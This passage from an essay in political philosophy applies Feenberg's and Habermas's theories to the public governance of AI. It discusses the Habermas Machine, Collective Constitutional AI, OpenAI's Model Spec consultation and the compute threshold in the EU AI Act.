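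A rule of this kind changes what Feenberg calls the technical code, which joins social and technical requirements in an accepted design. Engineers could previously leave a lead pipe in the ground and still meet the standard, but under the new code a proper water system has no lead pipes. As engineers get used to a new code, people forget that anyone had to fight for it. Feenberg describes a "technological unconscious" that hides protesters' role in many standards that now look purely technical.

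Public demands can sometimes be translated into technical design without compromise. Feenberg gives the example of electric cars, which meet demands from environmentalists and commuters that had seemed opposed. But he insists that politics remains necessary, because experts may start listening only after protests that look hostile.

*Technical politics* (Kirkpatrick, 2020) recounts two more of Feenberg's cases. Users of Minitel, an early French computer network, turned an electronic telephone directory into a way to find partners. People with HIV and AIDS campaigned to change the rules of drug trials so that they could take part and get medicines sooner. These cases show that people without technical authority can change how a system works. But Feenberg selected them as successes, so we can learn little from them about how often such efforts fail.

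### Mistaken publics and conflicting demands

Feenberg raises the most obvious difficulty, that the public can be wrong. Opponents of vaccination also distrust experts, speak from what they take to be experience and demand a change in medical practice. He replies that experts make mistakes too, and that the many successful interventions attract less notice because their results have become routine. The public need not submit to experts, but its challenges "must uncover actual problems capable of solution".

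This test separates Flint from the campaign against vaccines. In Flint, a laboratory found the lead. Researchers have looked for the link between vaccines and autism that many of these campaigners allege, and have not found it. Feenberg's account therefore gives experts an important role in checking complaints, which makes it less populist than it may appear. But the experts who check a complaint may work for the organization that caused the problem.

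Eugenics is a harder case. Kirkpatrick notes that Sweden, a model democracy, still practised it in the 1970s. Doctors and officials there sterilized people they judged unfit to have children. Experts easily translated this policy into procedures, with terrible results. Feenberg's test can catch a factual mistake, but it does not rule out a cruel aim that experts know how to achieve. Habermas's principle that everyone affected must be able to approve a norm does better, because the people facing sterilization had good reason to refuse.

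In *No escape from the technosystem?*, a long review of *Technosystem*, Susen (2020) complains that Feenberg never sets out criteria for distinguishing progressive changes from those that only look progressive. Feenberg has a partial answer. He prefers designs that take in a wider range of interests, especially those of people whom earlier designers ignored, and he describes progress as something people achieve by struggling against injustice. By this standard, the new pipes in Flint are clearly an improvement. The standard helps less when two neglected groups make conflicting demands and no design satisfies both. If some patients want cameras in their rooms for safety and others want privacy, considering more interests will not settle which demand should take priority.

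Susen also thinks Feenberg treats nearly all protest as ultimately about technology, when many struggles are mainly economic or cultural. In his later restatement, Feenberg grants that conflicts over environmental damage and privacy are not the only important ones. He makes the more modest claim, which is easier to defend, that these conflicts matter more than they used to and that political theorists have neglected them.

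Another reviewer of *Technosystem* argues that Feenberg neglects the political dilemmas of lay intervention. To influence experts, protesters have to put their demands in terms that experts accept, which may make them lose sight of the bias they set out to challenge. Winning may even make the system look fairer than it is. The political theorist Albena Azmanova calls this the "emancipation paradox".

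A technical change can meet one public demand and leave another unmet. In Flint, residents complained of both poisoned water and racial discrimination. Engineers can write a specification for lead, but no specification for pipes can cover discrimination, so a city might replace every pipe and still ignore the same neighbourhoods when the next problem arises. Similarly, an electric car manufacturer can satisfy environmentalists and commuters and make a profit while running its assembly line exactly as before.

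Feenberg can reply that each new constraint on a business reduces its operational autonomy, and that enough constraints would eventually make the technical system democratic. But a constraint on what a firm produces does not necessarily give anyone more say in its decisions. The reply is stronger for reforms that change who takes part, as when the AIDS patients won a role in drug trials as well as faster access to medicines.

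Kirkpatrick is also concerned with who takes part. Some people, including many women, decide early in life that technology is not for them, for reasons that go well beyond the design of any machine. He argues that Feenberg treats their exclusion as just another result of biased design. He also thinks Feenberg divides people too neatly into democratic users and managers. Hackers and gamers, for instance, have opened up computing but often enforce hierarchies of their own.

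Feenberg answers critics who find his view of power too binary by arguing that industry developed its technical traditions while workers and communities had no voice, and that these traditions are hard to overturn. He names Boeing and Volkswagen among the companies that have profited from their autonomy at the public's expense. This answer gives a good reason to keep managers' power at the centre of the theory, but it does not explain how people who have never seen technology as their concern would come to join the argument.

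## What the disagreement implies for public deliberation about AI

*Post-industrial discourses* (Feenberg, 1990) was an early version of the chapter on computers in Feenberg's 1991 book, which he later revised for *Transforming Technology*. He does not seem to have published anything about generative AI, so anyone who applies his theory to it has to infer his position from what he wrote about older machines.

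### The computer as automaton and as medium

In the revised chapter, Feenberg argues that computers can strengthen or weaken the people in charge. Managers can usually introduce a new technology without losing their position, and may use it to watch their staff more closely, which he calls the conservation of hierarchy. But subordinates can often use the same technology to weaken managers' control, which he calls democratic rationalization. In 1986, engineers at the Digital Equipment Corporation built a conferencing system for project teams. The company declined to control what its 125,000 employees discussed, and the system grew to 15,000 conferences, including one for people with multiple sclerosis and one on Heidegger. The employees could talk freely, but nothing in the example suggests that they gained a say in how the firm was run.

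Feenberg saw a similar choice in AI. Engineers who think of the computer as an automaton design it to command workers or make decisions in their place. He preferred the approach of Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, who called computers "machines for acting in language", meaning that people use them to communicate with one another. On this view, a program that seems intelligent is more like a word processor than a mind.

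Feenberg also compared two ways of building AI. Most researchers at the time wrote rules for manipulating symbols, while a minority worked on neural networks, which adjust themselves by trial and error. He associated the first approach with control from above and thought the idea of a self-organizing system had "emancipatory implications". The minority approach has since prevailed, and today's language models are neural networks. Yet a few companies control much of the equipment they run on. According to Neff's *Can Democracy Survive AI?* (2025), two American companies hold 55% of the world's cloud computing capacity. This concentration counts against Feenberg's hint that one technique is friendlier to democracy, but it fits his broader view that a technology's development depends on who controls it.

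Feenberg makes the same point in his later remarks on the Internet, where he blames corporate control for the spread of surveillance and targeted advertising. A handful of large companies had reason to invent ways of harvesting personal data. He writes that these corporations have colonized the Internet, and cites privacy advocates who want to return to its earlier, decentralized structure.

Habermas was just as worried. In his late book *A New Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere and Deliberative Politics* (2023), he describes social media as turning still more of the lifeworld into a commodity. Korn and Schröter explain his reasoning in *On a Potential Paradox of a Public Service Internet*. Users gather in what he calls semi-public spheres, where they confirm one another's judgements and come to suspect hypocrisy in anyone who claims to speak for a wider public. Newspapers and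 broadcasters used to select and check what reached the public. Platforms freed people from this "editorial tutelage" but refuse liability for the false claims they spread. Habermas wanted platforms to accept that liability, and wanted filtering for quality restored.

Feenberg thus sympathizes with dispersing control, while Habermas wanted to bring back something like editors. Korn and Schröter object that Habermas was imposing the model of radio and television on a medium with a different structure, and they doubt that such a medium can serve democracy, no matter who owns it. Still, Habermas's complaint was about how a medium works: who can publish, what users see and who checks it. That brought him closer to criticizing technical design than he had been in *The Theory of Communicative Action*.

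### The Habermas Machine

Habermas's theory of colonization suggests asking where people should use any AI system. Feenberg's two-level critique adds the question of who decides how to build it, because the people who control a design can make it serve their own interests.

Both questions apply to the "Habermas Machine", a system that drafts statements that people with different opinions might all accept. Researchers led by Google DeepMind published an experiment with it in *Science* in 2024. They hoped to ease a problem described by the political scientist James Fishkin, who argues that it is hard to combine equality, mass participation and careful deliberation. A national vote provides equality and mass participation without careful deliberation, while a citizens' assembly provides equality and deliberation but only for a small group.

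*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the machine works. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts several possible group statements. A second, the reward model, predicts how each person would rank them. The system then combines the predicted rankings as if counting votes and shows the group the winner or the top few. The participants choose among these and criticize the winning statement, and the machine uses the criticisms to draft a revision. A round on one question took about 15 minutes.

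The experiments had more than 5,700 participants. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reports that more than 56% preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The participants' criticisms improved the statements, and the researchers replicated their main findings with a representative sample of the British public.

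The method of counting looks like a technical detail, but it can decide the result. Suppose four patients and a nurse are discussing whether patients should take infusion pumps home. The machine drafts one statement in favour of pumps for everyone who wants them and another in favour of a small trial. It predicts each person's agreement on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Statement | Each of the four patients | Nurse | Average | Lowest score |
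|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps for everyone | 9 | 1 | 7.4 | 1 |
| Small trial | 6 | 5 | 5.8 | 5 |

A rule that maximizes average agreement selects pumps for everyone, while one based only on the least satisfied person selects the trial. If the machine counts rankings instead, pumps for everyone wins four to one. All three rules treat the participants impartially, and no technical test can show which is right.

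An earlier version of the system tried rules of the first two kinds. The Habermas Machine uses rankings because it is doubtful that strength of feeling can be compared between people, and because people might exaggerate theirs to gain influence. Tessler and colleagues call the counting rule a "transparent lever", which designers could adjust to give minorities more weight. They also report that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that people endorsed. In the experiment, the first statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to how many people held them. The revised statements gave minorities extra weight, which may be desirable but which the participants had not chosen.

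The first question, where to use such a machine, is just as awkward. Participants addressed their opinions and criticisms to the machine instead of to one another. If a hospital used it in place of the morning meeting, the nurse could no longer ask a patient to explain an objection, and the ward would lose the kind of exchange that Habermas wanted to protect. Tessler and colleagues assume that other people or systems will manage live discussion, so the machine could also summarize a meeting that has already taken place, which is much easier to defend.

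### What consensus leaves out

Some critics think the machine is based on a misunderstanding of Habermas. According to Zaghouani, Volpe argued in 2025 that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation, which depends on people's freedom to speak for themselves. On Volpe's reading, Habermas treated consensus as a precondition of the kind of discussion that should guide deliberation, and never said that deliberation should be organized to produce consensus.

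The objection has force because the reward model predicts whether people will endorse a statement, whatever their reasons. They might endorse it because it answers their objections, or because it is too vague to offend anyone. Habermas would count only the first as agreement reached through argument. Disagreement narrowed, which suggests that some participants reconsidered, but this does not show whether better arguments persuaded them.

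Palomo Hernández, also in 2025, argued that a system's goal, its training data and its way of combining opinions all reflect some idea of what deliberation is for. This is very close to Feenberg's argument about efficiency. A designer who wants to maximize agreement has to decide what counts as agreement and whose agreement counts. In a paper with Oleart, Palomo Hernández added that such technical fixes can take the politics out of public questions.

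Zaghouani responds with a design that people could contest. It would link each clause of a group statement to the contributions behind it, and check each link by regenerating the clause without that contribution. Every draft would have to include a minority criticism and name any remaining conflict of values. Participants could challenge clauses that misrepresented them up to three times per round, or more if they came from small groups. They would also help decide how much weight the system gives to agreement, diversity and neglected criticisms, and people would have to approve the result.

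This would give participants some of the control that the researchers held in 2024. Nobody has tested the whole design, and it might be too much work for most people. It also leaves the choice of language model, and the company that owns it, outside the discussion.

In *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, Reber (2025) is more dismissive of existing platforms, calling them an "engineers' democracy" that offers improved surveys. Reber helps direct Democratic Commons, a project that evaluates language models against five democratic principles and limits them to supporting tasks such as translation, summary and moderation. This is a more cautious use of AI than the Habermas Machine. But even a summary requires judgement about which opinions matter, and Reber admits that researchers know much less about how to evaluate a summary of a political debate than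 a translation.

### Asking the public to write the rules

The Habermas Machine uses AI to help people deliberate about other topics, but companies have also asked the public how AI itself should behave. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it invited users to report harmful answers. In *Bridging Deliberative Democracy and Deployment of Societal-Scale Technology*, Cooper (2023) pointed out that users could only rate individual answers and suggest better ones, not discuss with one another what the system should do or where it should be used.

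In 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. The company normally trained its models on a "constitution", a list of written principles that a model uses to criticize and revise its own answers. For the experiment, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Participants used Polis, an online platform that groups people by how they vote. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) explains that such platforms are built on the assumption that a statement represents the public if people who otherwise disagree support it.

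*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth, Lovitt et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which members of the public submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed some statements, combined similar ones and turned the most widely supported into a constitution, which overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. They then trained one model on each constitution. The two models performed equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias. Ordinary people's demands had therefore changed a technical system, which Feenberg calls translation. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from this work, on respect for disabled people, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

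In August 2025, OpenAI published a consultation on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. About 1,000 people from various countries ranked alternative answers to sensitive questions. OpenAI compared their rankings with what the document implied and found that the two mostly agreed. Where they differed, it drafted changes, then adopted some, postponed others and rejected a few. One rejected change would have allowed more tailored political content, which OpenAI thought could be used to target people on a large scale.

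The three exercises differed in what they let people influence:

| | Habermas Machine | Collective Constitutional AI | Model Spec consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the agenda | Researchers | Anthropic and its partner | OpenAI |
| What participants could influence | The wording of a group statement | The rules for an experimental model | Proposed changes to existing rules |
| What stayed closed | Training data, objective, counting rule, ownership | Original training data, training method, deployment, ownership | Training data, training method, deployment, ownership |
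| Whether the result bound anyone | No | No | No, OpenAI decided what to adopt |

In Feenberg's terms, all three left the companies' operational autonomy almost intact. Participants could say how a chatbot should answer a question about politics, but not whether a school or an employer should use one, or whether the company should build a more powerful model. The public's rules governed behaviour after others had settled the rest of the design. OpenAI's refusal also shows why a company might want to make the final decision, since a majority of survey respondents can support something dangerous.

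Not every result should have been binding. Revel and Pénigaud argue that an AI-made summary of public opinion is one reasonable interpretation among several, because what a public wants depends partly on how someone asks. They compare such summaries to a compass, which helps people find their way without fixing the route, and warn against using them to make binding decisions. A company could accept this and still limit its own autonomy, for example by promising to publish its reasons whenever it rejects a proposal, or by letting an independent body choose the questions.

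### The case against public control of design

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich goes further in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), opposing calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that AI development does not create the demand for legitimacy that would justify these calls, and that wider participation would duplicate the work of existing institutions. It would also take time and money, which can lead to new injustices, and a public that concentrates on AI may overlook other moral problems. He thinks participation is the wrong response to the injustices that worry its supporters, and would prefer to make the agencies that already govern technology more democratic.

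Habermas could agree with much of this, since he expected public opinion to work through parliaments and the law. On legitimacy, Feenberg would reply that a device can direct people whether or not they accept its authority. This matters more where people cannot avoid the system. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's tone can usually try another, but someone whose benefits depend on an automated assessment cannot. The case for a public say in design is therefore much stronger for the benefits system, and who should control AI depends partly on where it is used.

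Speed is a more serious difficulty. Tessler and colleagues recount how Americans changed the rules for allocating donated kidneys. In the early 2000s, the system considered how long patients had waited and how many years of life a transplant would probably add. Critics asked whether this was unfair to older people and whether it ignored medical urgency. After repeated consultations with patients, doctors and others, a new algorithm with ten variables was adopted, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it. The public had helped redesign a technical system that was used to make real decisions. But the process took 20 years, and AI companies would replace their models many times in that period.

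AI mediation might shorten such consultations, though it would add another system whose design the public could question. The consultations would also still require expertise. Patients can say that a rule treats them unfairly, but somebody has to calculate how a different rule would affect survival.

In an interview, *Technology, culture and critical theory* (Feenberg and McCarthy, 2023), Feenberg says he is not convinced that democratic interventions in technology should be institutionalized, because the work is specialized and takes a long time. He considers protests, lawsuits and boycotts, which usually follow a problem, more important than citizen juries. He might therefore see more promise in a lawsuit over an automated benefits system than in any of the three consultations.

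This approach suits harms that people can notice and repair, such as the contaminated water in Flint. It offers less protection against an AI system that causes sudden or irreversible damage, because protest would come too late. Such dangers require decisions before release, when the public has little experience to draw on and knows less than experts and officials. Feenberg's theory gives good reasons to distrust a company that makes those decisions alone, but his preference for later protest leaves open who should make them instead.

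### A threshold that looks neutral

Experts cannot avoid political choices by agreeing on a number. Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" have extra duties, such as testing for dangers and reporting serious incidents. Regulators presume that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

The threshold covers only the calculations that go into training a model, so it is less neutral than it looks, even though a calculation counts the same whichever company performs it. Many models also give better answers if they work through a problem at length when someone asks a question. A company that relies on this method could offer a very capable system and stay below the threshold, even if a rival's system that is no more capable crosses it because of longer training.

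The threshold could therefore have what Feenberg calls a formal bias. The European Commission could correct it by classifying models below the threshold as a systemic risk or by changing the threshold. But officials would then have to judge which capabilities matter, a judgment the number had seemed to make unnecessary. Citizens who want stricter control of powerful AI would have to ask what the threshold measures as well as how high it is, because the measure helps determine which companies face the extra duties and which methods they turn to instead.
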